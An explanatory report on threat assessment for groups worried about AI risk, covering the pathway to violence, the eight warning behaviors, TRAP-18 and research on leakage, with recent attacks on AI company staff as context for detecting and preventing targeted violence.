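# Detecting pathways to violence among people alarmed by AI risk

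## What threat assessment is, and why AI safety groups now need it

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards a planned attack, early enough for somebody to step in. The US Secret Service developed it to protect presidents, and schools, employers and police forces have since adapted it to the threats they face. Groups that campaign about the risks of artificial intelligence had little practical reason to learn it until two cases reached the police within five months. The first concerned Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, and an alleged threat against OpenAI staff in November 2025. The second concerned Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had posted on the public forums of Stop AI and of a separate group, Pause AI. Prosecutors charge him with attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026; he has pleaded not guilty. Both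 groups condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Membership lists are little help in finding people who may turn violent, because people can take part in open forums and public protests without joining. Those who notice that something is wrong with someone are mostly volunteers.

### The terms

Targeted violence is violence that someone plans in advance against a chosen person, group or place. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, adds that the motive is irrelevant and that the act is generally unrelated to other crime. The term therefore covers assassination, school shootings, workplace attacks and terrorism, but not bar fights or robberies that go wrong. *Threat Assessment Glossary* (Bulling and Scalora, 2013) contrasts targeted violence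 with "affective" violence, an unplanned reaction to a perceived danger in the immediate surroundings. Prevention depends on this difference, because planning takes time and requires actions that other people can see.

Threat assessment, in the strict sense, means gathering and weighing information to judge whether a particular person is moving towards targeted violence. Threat management means the steps that follow to lower the risk, from a conversation to an arrest. Bulling and Scalora list steps such as interviewing the person, redirecting his attention, dismissing or banning him, getting a court order, monitoring him discreetly, and deliberately doing nothing for the time being. Practitioners often use "threat assessment" loosely for the whole sequence, which the Secret Service sums up as identify, assess and manage. It is better to keep the two apart, because a moderator who cannot judge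 how dangerous someone is may still be able to help lower the risk.

The Secret Service guide illustrates the method with an imaginary family who call the police about a relative. He blames his former boss for the loss of his job and for his divorce, and says he has nothing left to lose. A conventional investigation starts with a crime, but he has not committed one. An assessor would talk to him and the people around him, check what they say against records, and look for ways to relieve whatever is pushing him towards violence.

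Threat assessment, as Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) describe it in *Threat Assessment*, examines what a person has done lately that suggests movement towards violence against a particular target. Profiling judges by type of person. Detectives use it after a crime to narrow a field of suspects, and Borum and colleagues allow that it may work there, but it fails at predicting violence. Personnel literature of the 1990s described the violent employee as a white man in his mid-thirties who keeps to himself. Nearly everyone who fits that description will never attack a colleague, and some attackers do not fit it. The classic portrait of the American assassin was male, which would have ruled out Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, who both tried to kill President Gerald Ford in 1975. A moderator who looked for anxious young men who read about human extinction would find a great many, without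 learning whether any of them was moving towards violence.

General violence risk assessment is closer to threat assessment and easier to confuse with it. It estimates how likely someone is to be violent towards anyone. Researchers built its tools mainly on studies of convicted offenders and psychiatric patients, whom courts and hospitals must decide whether to release. For those groups, statistical formulas generally do as well as clinicians' judgement or better. One review of 58 data sets, which Borum and colleagues cite, found that formulas were more accurate than clinicians over periods of a year or more and about as accurate over shorter ones. The tools are poorly suited to targeted violence, because a would-be attacker may have neither a criminal record nor a diagnosis, and such attacks are so rare that a formula can hardly predict them accurately. Borum and colleagues nevertheless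 insist that this rarity is no reason to ignore a particular case, such as a worker threatening to kill his supervisor.

Threat assessment involves some prediction, although the Secret Service maintains that it is not prediction at all, since its purpose is to find and address what is driving a person towards violence. An assessor can help a desperate man without estimating the probability that he will kill someone. But the choice between a friendly talk and a call to the police depends on a guess about what he will do, and a wrong guess can harm someone.

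### The Exceptional Case Study Project

The evidence behind threat assessment comes from a study of assassins. Robert Fein, a psychologist who worked with the Secret Service, and the agent Bryan Vossekuil began the Exceptional Case Study Project in 1992. Fein recalled in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011) that the agency had dealt with four would-be assassins whose cases barely reached the news, and its leaders wanted to know more about how such people behave. Fein and Vossekuil collected court, police, medical and social service records on all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or come close to doing so, between 1949 and 1996. They and their colleagues also interviewed 24 of them.

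Fein and Vossekuil (1998) report in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* that the 83 people they studied accounted for 74 attacks and near-attacks. Sixteen acted as members of groups and 67 acted alone. The target was a president in 25 of the incidents, a film, sports or media celebrity in 14, and a business executive in only three.

No single profile fitted these people. Their ages ran from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. But around two-thirds were socially isolated, many had a history of serious depression or despair, almost all had a history of grievances, and more than half had suffered a major loss or setback in the year before. Millions of harmless people have had the same troubles. Fein and Vossekuil studied only attackers and near-attackers, with no comparison group of people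 who had the same troubles and hurt nobody, so their counts cannot show how much any one feature raises the risk.

Fein and Vossekuil (1999) concluded in *Assassination in the United States* that every attack or near-attack was the end of an understandable course of thinking and action, which outsiders could often have noticed. Almost half of the 83 subjects had held delusional ideas at some time, but those ideas seldom led directly to the attack, and most of the mentally ill subjects could still plan. Politics also explained little. Fein and Vossekuil identified eight motives, most of them personal, including fame, revenge, a wish to die and a wish to save the country or the world. Someone who attacked an AI company in the name of humanity could have several of these motives at once.

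The most useful finding concerned threats. None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat. Among all 83, fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or warned a law enforcement agency of their plans. Yet two-thirds had said or written something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

A later study, *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016), found much the same on direct threats. It identified 56 attacks by searching press reports year by year, and checked some of them against court and police files. Of the 39 attackers with enough information to tell, two (5%) had threatened the target directly. The only person in both samples is Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who aimed his bombs at people he associated with modern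 technology.

The two studies differ on attackers' personal histories. Fein and Vossekuil found few arrests for violent crime, whereas Meloy and Amman found a history of criminal violence in 28 of the 36 attackers whose past they could trace. Part of the gap must come from different definitions and missing records, but it is still a good reason to distrust any list of traits drawn from one set of attackers.

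Neither sample contains much evidence about attacks on company executives. Meloy and Amman counted two business leaders among 58 victims, and in 2016 they knew of no systematic research on such attacks. Applying these findings to people angry at AI companies means extrapolating from cases involving presidents, judges and film stars.

### Making a threat and posing one

This work produced the distinction on which the rest of the field depends, between making a threat, which means expressing it, and posing one, which means having the intention and capacity to attack, whether or not the person ever says so. In *Threat Assessment*, a paper for the US Justice Department, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) write that some people who make threats also pose them, many do not, and some who pose threats never make any. The Secret Service investigates thousands of threats against the people it protects,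 and Borum and colleagues report that very few of those who made the threats ever tried to harm anyone under protection.

Fein and colleagues open their paper with a case relevant to any protest movement. In April 1993, a few weeks after an anti-abortion activist murdered a doctor in Florida, Mary Schumacher led a group of anti-abortion protesters near Boston in prayer and called the killing a tragedy. A young man named John Salvi interrupted her, and afterwards told her in a rage that the killer was a hero. He threatened nobody, but Schumacher was worried enough to mention him to a police officer that day. Twenty months later he was arrested and charged with killing two people and wounding five at two clinics.

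Schumacher judged him by his manner and his admiration for a killer, and a rule based only on threats would have missed him. But Fein and Vossekuil warn that their figures do not justify ignoring threats, because a prompt response may have stopped some of the people who made them, and those people would be missing from a study of attackers.

Two incidents at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 show how hard it is to judge from words alone whether someone is dangerous. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who slipped into the company's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, but he might have been a worried informant, a man in a mental health crisis or a danger himself. The incident ended without violence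 or arrest. In the same month, a man who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly posted a threat of gruesome violence against employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. His words were far worse, but they don't show whether he had taken any steps towards acting on them.

### Who is in scope

In September 2026, 52% of Americans worried about AI, according to Krištopaitytė (2026), *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Among adults alone that would be well over 100 million people, so worry cannot identify who might become violent. Apocalyptic beliefs are also common. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times.

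People worry about AI for largely unrelated reasons. Those who fear extinction think that systems more capable than humans could escape human control. Pause AI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt to the most advanced systems and prohibits violence. Its separate American organisation also rejects lawbreaking, and its leader, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans for civil disobedience. Blocking a doorway is illegal but is not targeted violence, and Stop AI says it is committed to nonviolence. The fear is also common inside the industry, and Abrams quotes both Altman and Elon Musk on how badly the technology could go wrong.

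Opponents of data centers and workers who expect to lose their jobs do not need to believe any of this. Their complaints concern electricity bills, land, wages and surveillance at work. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, compares today's critics with the Luddites, the English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. In his account, the Luddites objected to the unchecked introduction of machines and turned to violence after nobody listened.

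Anti-technology extremists reject industrial society as a whole. Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign lasted nearly twenty years, wanted to bring down modern technology, and a safer AI model or a pause in training would not have satisfied him. Lubrano told Goldman that it is easy to conflate such people with groups that seek regulation or a pause, and that it would be wrong to blame those groups for violence merely because they exist. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both Pause AI and Stop AI, counters that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even without a call to violence. She may be right about some individuals, but her argument concerns what a movement should say in public and does not help a moderator decide about one member. Threat assessment covers anyone whose conduct suggests preparation for violence, whichever of these beliefs they hold.

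Three other incidents often appear beside the two main cases, and the evidence of motive differs in each:

- A second incident took place at Altman's property in April 2026, soon after the first. Closeness in time and place does not establish that the people involved had any view about AI.
- Someone fired shots at the house of a local councilman and, according to press reports, left a note against data centers. That points to a dispute over land and development, and gives no sign of a fear of extinction.
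- The Zizians are a small group that Abrams describes as cult-like and links to six deaths. Its leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the Rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and in the dangers of AI. Abrams, who stresses that LaSota does not represent that community, holds that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. The choice of victims makes this hard to accept as an account of the killings. The dead include a California landlord who had been in a dispute with his tenants, a couple in Pennsylvania and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, none of whom had any part in building AI.

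## The pathway to violence and the eight warning behaviors

An assessor has to rely on what a person does, because beliefs about AI do not show who may turn violent. Two descriptions of dangerous conduct dominate the field. Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston divided the approach to an attack into stages. Calhoun led the research behind the U.S. Marshals Service's method of judging risks to federal judges, and Weston supervised a California unit that investigated threats to state officials. J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, and his colleagues listed eight warning behaviors that tend to appear as an attack comes nearer. An assessor can use the stages to judge how far someone has gone and the warning behaviors to recognise that something has changed.

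### The six stages

Because planned violence takes work, Calhoun and Weston model it as a series of six steps: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. They call this series the path to intended violence, and most later writers call it the pathway to violence. *Understanding Hunters*, a chapter of their book on threat management, defines the steps, and their Police Chief article *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent* (2022) explains to police officers how to spot them. The fullest guide to who might notice which signs is *US Violent Extremist Mobilization Indicators* (2025), a booklet by the National Counterterrorism Center, FBI and DHS that matches 42 signs with the people likely to see each one.

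Grievance, the motive, is the person's belief that someone has wronged him. Friends or colleagues can often tell, because he keeps coming back to it. Calhoun and Weston write in Police Chief that this preoccupation can appear abruptly, and that losing a job, a partner or a home may set off unusual behavior. CISA's *Pathway to Violence* (2025), a fact sheet from the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure, lists other signs colleagues could notice, including talk of retribution, withdrawal from friends and a change in performance at work. All of these signs are common. A man who lost his job to automation and blames one AI company for it has a grievance in this sense, but so do many people who will never do more than complain.

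Ideation means settling on violence as justified and necessary. Outsiders can only infer it from what the person says or writes, for example that peaceful methods have failed or that somebody who attacked a similar target was right. NCTC, FBI and DHS classify such remarks as signs of motivation that do not necessarily indicate an impending attack. They also warn that the US Constitution may protect strong rhetoric and even a general philosophical acceptance of violence. The difficulty of interpreting these remarks arises more often in groups worried about AI than in most others, because their members argue about what would be permissible to prevent human extinction. A person who writes that he has made up his mind and is at peace with it reveals more about himself than one who defends violence in a thought experiment.

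In the research and planning stage, the person works out how to carry out the attack. Outsiders mostly see questions about a target's habits, routines or building. Calhoun and Weston think such questions justify some checking, though not always a full police investigation, and they stress that most conduct along the path is legal. In a protest movement, many such questions have innocent explanations. The organiser of a lawful picket also needs to know where a company's offices are and when its staff arrive, though asking where a particular executive parks is harder to explain innocently.

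Preparation means gathering what the plan requires. Relatives, housemates and shop staff are better placed to notice it than people who know the person only online. Calhoun and Weston give the example of target practice, which is innocent in itself but worrying when the person has a deep grudge against somebody. Federal agencies also count it as preparation when people leave a larger group to form a closed one where they can discuss specific violence, or hide or delete accounts to conceal a plan. The training company Humintell (2024) warns in its slides that a person who has begun to act on a plan may talk to others much less or stop altogether. Members of an online group may therefore mainly notice that he has gone quiet, though most people who go quiet online do so for harmless reasons.

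Breach means getting past the target's security, however basic, in order to launch the attack. Guards, receptionists and neighbours are the most likely witnesses. The man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby in April 2026 physically got past its security, whatever his intentions. The agencies list family, people in the community and business staff as possible observers of an attack rehearsal, but not online contacts. They do list online contacts for 35 of the 42 signs, including farewell messages and final statements, which may mean that an attack is only hours or days away.

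The attack itself is the last stage, and a witness can then do little except call the emergency services.

### Hunters and howlers

The studies of assassins in section one showed that few attackers warn their targets. Building on this finding, Calhoun and Weston distinguish hunters, who attack without threatening, from howlers, who threaten without ever attacking, in *Protecting Judicial Officials* (2006), a Bureau of Justice Assistance bulletin for American courts. The courts encountered many apparent howlers. The U.S. Marshals Service received about 200 reports a year of inappropriate messages and approaches to federal judges at the start of the 1990s, and over 700 in 2004. Attackers killed three federal judges between 1979 and 2006. In a 1999 survey of 1,029 state judges in Pennsylvania, just over half reported such a contact within the past year, and 1.2% reported an assault. Not every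 contact in these counts was a threat, but inappropriate contacts were far more common than attacks.

Calhoun and Weston advise court staff to ask separately whether a person who causes alarm behaves like people who attack and whether he behaves like people who only threaten. This stops an assessor from treating a lack of evidence for one answer as evidence for the other. In an online group, for example, one member might abuse an AI company's staff every day but show no interest in where any of them live or work. Another might always be polite but ask over several weeks about a single employee's travel plans. Moderators will probably ban the first member and may not consider the second.

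The labels "hunter" and "howler" depend on the outcome. Nobody can know that a person is a howler until he has gone his whole life without attacking, and some people threaten and then attack, so they fit neither label. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) examined the police and court files on 11 attacks at German schools between 1999 and 2013. One attacker had first threatened a target nearly six years in advance. In eight of the 11 cases, the last threat or disclosure came on the day of the attack or the day before. The labels are therefore best used to describe conduct, not people. A threat is a reason to look for planning and should never be dismissed on the grounds that "people who threaten don't act".

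### What the model cannot show

Calhoun and Weston's model works backwards from attacks. Attackers fit it almost by definition, because nobody carries out a planned assault without a motive, a decision, a plan and a way of reaching the target. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior* supports this with non-public records from Britain. The vast majority of lone-actor terrorists in those records had a grievance, a growing intent to act, increasing capability and a plan before their attack or arrest. But everyone in the study had attacked or planned to, so it doesn't show how many other people went some way along the same path and stopped.

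Most people on the pathway appear to stop before violence. TorchStone Global, a security firm, writes in *Where the Attack Cycle Intersects the Pathway to Violence* that many people with grievances never consider violence, that not everyone who fantasises about it makes a plan, and that some planners give up, either because somebody intervenes or for their own reasons. The firm gives no figures, and good ones would be hard to get because people who abandon an idea seldom tell a researcher. Meloy (2012) describes the same problem among people who come to the attention of threat assessors, since nobody can know after an intervention which of them would have attacked.

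People also don't always move through the six stages in order. Someone who already has what he needs can skip preparation, and there is almost no security to breach when the target walks down a public street. A person may decide and act within a day, or spend years going back and forth between resentment and planning. In the German school cases, the first observed sign of research or preparation came an average of 760 days before the attack, with a median of 360. An observer can use the model to tell a complaint from a plan, but not to predict when an attack will happen.

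### The eight warning behaviors

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed the eight warning behaviors after reviewing earlier research, and illustrated them with cases of assassination, mass murder, stalking and terrorism. A warning behavior is a current pattern of conduct thought to show that the risk of targeted violence is rising. The eight do not form a sequence, and an attacker need not show all of them. The warning is usually a change from the person's normal behavior, so people who have known him for a while are better placed to notice it. The examples below all concern an imaginary online group that campaigns against advanced AI.

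Pathway behavior is research, planning or preparation for an attack. It combines the middle stages of Calhoun and Weston's model into one warning behavior. For example, a member might privately ask two people who once protested at a company's headquarters which door its chief executive uses, when no protest is planned and the member will not say why he is asking.

Fixation is an intense preoccupation with a person or cause that usually damages work, study or relationships. For example, a member who used to chat about films and football might now bring up the same executive in every reply, whatever the topic, and mention that he has stopped going to lectures.

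Identification means a person has come to see himself as a soldier for the cause, or models himself on earlier attackers, soldiers or police. He might replace his profile picture with a photograph of a convicted bomber and begin signing his posts with a military rank.

Novel aggression is a first act of violence unrelated to the target. The person may be testing whether he is capable of violence. For example, a mild-mannered member of a group might tell the others that he hit a stranger on a bus and that it was easier than he expected.

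An energy burst is a rise in the number or variety of activities connected with the target. According to Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS), the activities may be fairly harmless in themselves, and the burst usually comes in the days or weeks before an attack. For example, a member who used to post once a week might, in two days, post forty times about one company, write to three of its former employees and book a trip to its home city. The Humintell slides suggest that an assessor would also worry if the same person suddenly fell silent. Because both more and less activity can count as warnings, it is easy to find one in almost anybody's record in hindsight.

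Leakage is telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. For example, a member might write to a friend in a private chat that a certain researcher "won't be around by the summer", then say he was joking.

Last resort behavior is growing desperation that leads a person to see violence as the only option left. Virginia DCJS adds that a loss in love or at work often triggers it. For example, a member's relationship might end the same week the group's petition fails, and he might write that talking was a waste of time, he cannot wait any longer and only force remains. Many peaceful people in the movement also believe that time is short, so the warning sign is the conclusion that only violence is left.

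The eighth warning behavior is a direct threat of violence, made to the target. For example, a group member emails a company's staff to say that he will hurt them and posts a screenshot in the group. If he had written the same words only to the group, they would count as leakage.

### What TRAP-18 adds

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, combines these eight warning behaviors with ten characteristics that usually develop over a longer time. Meloy developed it to assess people who may commit terrorism alone or in small cells. Allely and Wicks's review, *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, describes all 18 items and the research on them up to late 2021.

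Three of the ten characteristics concern a person's convictions. He combines a personal grievance with moral outrage, he has an ideology that justifies acting on it, and his thinking has become simple and absolute. According to the Humintell slides, this last change means that he stops examining his beliefs critically and loses his sense of humour, and his anger at opponents turns to contempt and then to disgust. Three more concern his relationships: rejection by an extremist or other group he wanted to join, dependence on an online community, and failure to form a lasting sexual relationship. Another three concern his history: thwarted ambitions in work or study, a mental disorder, and past criminal violence. The tenth is creativity, meaning that the planned act is new in some way and that others may imitate it.

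An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown, starting with the warning behaviors. If even one is present, the case calls for active management, which might include interviews with the person and his family, a review of records and a safety plan for those at risk. If he shows a cluster of the longer-standing characteristics but no warning behavior, the assessor monitors the case and reviews it regularly. Assessors are not supposed to add the items into a score, although Allely and Wicks remark that the rule for choosing between management and monitoring is a rudimentary form of scoring. They also caution that nobody should make an assessment from the short definitions without training and the manual. A volunteer can use the definitions to decide what to pass on to a professional.

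The ten characteristics would be a poor filter for an AI campaign group. Plenty of harmless members are morally outraged, have a worked-out view of the world, spend much of their social life online and have had trouble finding work. Monitoring everyone with a few of these features would mean monitoring much of the membership. The item on rejection raises another problem, because banning a member for talking about violence may add to his rejections.

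The order of the items is better established. Meloy and three colleagues traced when each one appeared in the lives of 125 lone-actor terrorists, and found that nearly all the longer-standing characteristics came before the warning behaviors. The exception was fixation, which came before the change in thinking. In the Justice Trends interview *Dr. Reid Meloy*, Meloy adds that fixation typically precedes identification, which he regards as a powerful sign of rising risk. The study included only terrorists, so it cannot show how often people become fixated without turning to terrorism.

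### Which behaviors separate violent people from the rest

Warning signs are useful only if dangerous people show them more often than harmless people do. In the first good test, Meloy, Hoffmann and two colleagues compared pupils at German schools who had carried out attacks with pupils who had alarmed their schools but had no intention of attacking. Attackers showed pathway behavior, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort behavior much more often. The comparison included only 31 pupils, so a few cases could have changed the result.

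Meloy co-authored two studies, published in 2019, that applied the warning behaviors to terrorism. In one, he and five colleagues compared terrorist attackers with people the authorities had treated as a security concern but who had not attacked. Allely and Wicks report that pathway behavior, identification, energy burst and last resort behavior were significantly more common among the attackers. Every attacker had shown at least one of the eight behaviors. Only 18% of the attackers had made a direct threat, and direct threats were significantly more common among the non-attackers. The authorities had probably noticed many of the non-attackers because they had made threats, which would exaggerate this difference.

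The samples were small, and the two groups differed in demographics and time period. Some non-attackers may have had no violent intent, while others may have held back because someone intervened, and the researchers could not tell them apart. A person whom police had stopped midway through planning an attack therefore counted as a non-attacker, which tends to make the behaviors look like weaker warning signs than they are.

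In the other 2019 study, Goodwill and Meloy used a statistical technique to map the 18 items, placing items close together when the same people tended to show them. Six of the eight warning behaviors formed a cluster, with the attackers near it. The other two, novel aggression and direct threats, were far from the cluster. The longer-standing characteristics appeared in attackers and non-attackers alike, apart from three that were close to the warning behaviors: grievance with moral outrage, an ideology, and changes in thinking and emotion. Recent conduct therefore distinguished attackers better than personal history did. The three exceptions concern conviction, and they are the longer-standing characteristics most likely to appear in any political movement.

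Hindsight affects all this work. After an attack, investigators read the attacker's diary, search his phone and interview everyone he knew, whereas the file on a non-attacker may hold only a couple of reports. Signs will look more frequent in the thicker file even if both men behaved identically. Ahlig and colleagues partly addressed this by counting only what other people had noticed before the attack. The results are still encouraging, because in all 11 cases somebody had noticed another warning behavior before the first leakage or direct threat. But those observers seldom understood what the behavior meant. In one case the earliest behavior the researchers counted occurred when the future attacker was four, and nobody could have drawn a useful conclusion from it.

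*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 adults from the general public, nearly all in the United States, who reported having made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. It excluded anyone who had made the threat in the same situation as an attack, so that warning behaviors had time to appear between the two. The 133 who said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviors, compared with 2.1 among the 124 who said they had not.

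The table shows the school and terrorism comparisons beside the survey. "More common" means the researchers found a behavior significantly more often among attackers. The survey percentages are shares of each group. Almond and colleagues report most of theirs as shares of the whole sample, which makes the behaviors look rarer than they were.

| Warning behavior | School attackers | Terrorist attackers (2019) | Violent threateners (133) | Non-violent threateners (124) |
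|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | More common | More common | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) |
| Fixation | More common | No clear difference | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) |
| Identification | More common | More common | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) |
| Novel aggression | More common | No clear difference | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) |
| Energy burst | No clear difference | More common | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) |
| Leakage | No clear difference | No clear difference | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) |
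| Last resort | More common | More common | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) |
| Direct threat | No clear difference | Less common | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) |

Every behavior was more common among the violent participants, though direct threats were only slightly more common. Nearly a third of the non-violent people had been fixated on their target, and almost one in five had done some research or planning. Under the TRAP-18 rule that a single warning behavior calls for active management, at least 91 of the 124 non-violent people would need active management because of their threats alone.

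Because the behaviors overlap so much, Almond and colleagues also tested which ones add information once the others are known, and found three. With the other two held constant, pathway behavior multiplied the odds of violence by 3.95, energy burst by 3.49 and novel aggression by 2.91. Pathway behavior alone had multiplied the odds roughly tenfold, but much of that effect disappeared because planners tended to show the other two signs as well. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Tripling them raises a 50% chance to 75%, but a chance of one in 10,000 only to about three in 10,000.

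Almond and colleagues also repeated the mapping exercise. Six behaviors clustered, as they had among the terrorists, but this time the outliers were direct threats and last resort behavior. The same pattern appeared among violent and non-violent people, though more loosely among the non-violent, and no combination of signs distinguished the violent ones. Only one pair of behaviors differed between the groups. Planning and last resort desperation went together fairly often in the violent group (a correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all in the non-violent group (0.15). This is a single result from 28 comparisons, but it survived a strict correction for their number. It also makes sense, because a person who has a plan and sees no alternative has less reason to stop.

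The survey's rankings differ from those found in research on attackers. In a handbook chapter reviewing a decade of research, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that pathway behavior, identification and last resort behavior best separate attackers from non-attackers. Of these, only pathway behavior is also on the survey's list. A likely reason is that most of the violence in the survey was not committed for a cause, while seeing oneself as a soldier and seeing violence as the last remaining option are typical of people who attack for one. The terrorism studies are small, but they are more relevant to a person who might attack an AI company to save humanity.

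There are also reasons to doubt the survey's answers. Almond and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50. Workers had to state that they had made a threat before they could take the survey, which gave some of them a reason to invent one. To catch careless and automated answers, the researchers asked at the beginning and end how the participant knew the person he had threatened, and they dropped the 88 of 345 people whose answers did not match. This check would not have caught someone who lied consistently. Of the 133 violent participants, 24 reported an attempted or completed homicide and four reported human trafficking. Those numbers are surprisingly high for a group of online workers, 95% of whom had been to college and 84% of whom were in a relationship.

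Almond and colleagues measured each warning behavior with one question, which participants answered about events up to several years old. Participants reported the violence and the warning signs in the same sitting, so anyone inclined to say yes to everything would report both, creating a link between them where none existed. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The questions asked about conduct before the threat, so they could miss whatever a person did between threatening and attacking, the period an assessor would most want to know about.

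The analysis defined violence as any actual or attempted bodily harm and considered only whether it had occurred, so a shove counted the same as an attempted murder. Many of the incidents must have been quarrels that escalated with little planning. Because everyone in the survey had made a threat, it contains no information about the people Calhoun and Weston call hunters, who say nothing to their targets before they attack.

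## Leakage: whom attackers tell and why it goes unreported

Attackers who say nothing to their targets have often talked to someone else about their plans. Members of an online group may be the people an attacker talks to, so they are well placed to notice this leakage, but they can also easily explain it away.

### What counts as leakage

Mary Ellen O'Toole introduced the term *leakage* in a study of school violence for the FBI in 2000. She defined it as a pupil revealing, on purpose or not, clues to feelings, fantasies, attitudes or intentions that might point to coming violence. A poem or a doodle could qualify. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, narrowed the definition to telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. Under the narrower definition, a short story about a massacre may be a sign of fixation or identification, but it is leakage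 only if the writer also conveys that he means to do something similar. This helps moderators, because the older definition covers almost any dark remark. Many researchers still use something close to the older definition, so they report higher rates of leakage.

Leaks differ in how much they reveal. Meloy and O'Toole cite a study of 30 adult mass murderers, 67% of whom had leaked. Half of the leakers had described the place, the victims or the time. The others had made threats that were at least partly general, such as "I'm going hunting". A listener with no other reason to worry would probably ignore that remark.

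Most leaks are spoken, but Meloy and O'Toole also count diaries, blogs, videos and text messages. Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, wrote in his diary for months that Kennedy must die. Weeks before the killing, he also told a garbage collector that he would kill Kennedy, and the collector did nothing. The diary counts as leakage because someone could have found it, but only the garbage collector was warned. Some leaks slip out under strain, and the person may regret them at once, while others are deliberate. A man who killed three women at a Pennsylvania gym in 2009 had been writing about his plan on a personal blog since the previous year.

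Attackers also reveal their intentions in ways they can take back, such as jokes or hypothetical questions. After a school shooting in Finland in 2007, a student told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his own school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. The next year he killed ten people there. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) describes a man who told a colleague that he would like to shoot the president. The colleague said he would report it to the FBI, then changed his mind when the man claimed to have been joking. The man later carried out a mass shooting in Binghamton, New York, in 2009. Before the 2016 attack on a nightclub in Orlando, the gunman asked his wife how bad it would be if somebody attacked a club. A hypothetical question like that is a weak sign by itself, especially in a group whose members argue about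 ethics through hypothetical cases, but a listener can still ask the person why he wants to know.

### How many attackers leak

The largest of these studies covers 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each killing at least four people. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) used diaries, court and police records and press reports to code what each had said beforehand. Seventy-nine (46.5%) had leaked, 35 by speaking specifically of a shooting and 44 by threatening violence in more general terms. Fifty-two had leaked in person and only ten online, though many of the attacks predate social media. The listeners included 15 colleagues or bosses, 14 wives or girlfriends, eight friends or neighbours and five bartenders or waitresses. Only two had told the police, and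 only three had told a mental health professional.

Two other American studies found slightly higher rates. *Foreshadowing targeted violence* (Silver, Horgan and Gill, 2017) examined 115 public mass murderers who attacked between 1990 and 2014. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013. It relied almost entirely on police investigation files, which usually contain more about a person's private life than press reports do.

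Researchers report more leakage among terrorists who act alone or nearly alone. In *Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied 55 such people using 198 variables. They found that most were poor at keeping secrets and revealed their motives or capabilities months or even years ahead. In *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, Rose and Morrison (2021) used court records to study 31 people in the United States who had planned, carried out or helped with attacks inspired by the Islamic State.

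| Study | People studied | What the researchers counted | Share who leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass public shooters | Intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| Silver, Simons and Craun | 63 active shooters | Clues to violent intent, including boasts and innuendo | 56% |
| Silver, Horgan and Gill | 115 public mass murderers | Written or spoken signs of coming violence | 58% |
| Rose and Morrison | 31 lone-actor terrorists | Support for violence, intent or details of a plan | 83.9% |
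| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone-actor terrorists | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
| Lankford and colleagues | The 15 deadliest US public mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

Much of the variation in leakage rates comes from what each team counted. The 86% in the table, which Rose and Morrison quote, refers to people who had shared their convictions, and a person can do that without planning anything. Rose and Morrison also cite a 2014 study of 119 lone actors in which the rate varied with what was counted. Other people knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79% of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to engage in terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58%. The 64% figure is the closest to Meloy and O'Toole's definition, and it is not far above the rates for mass murderers.

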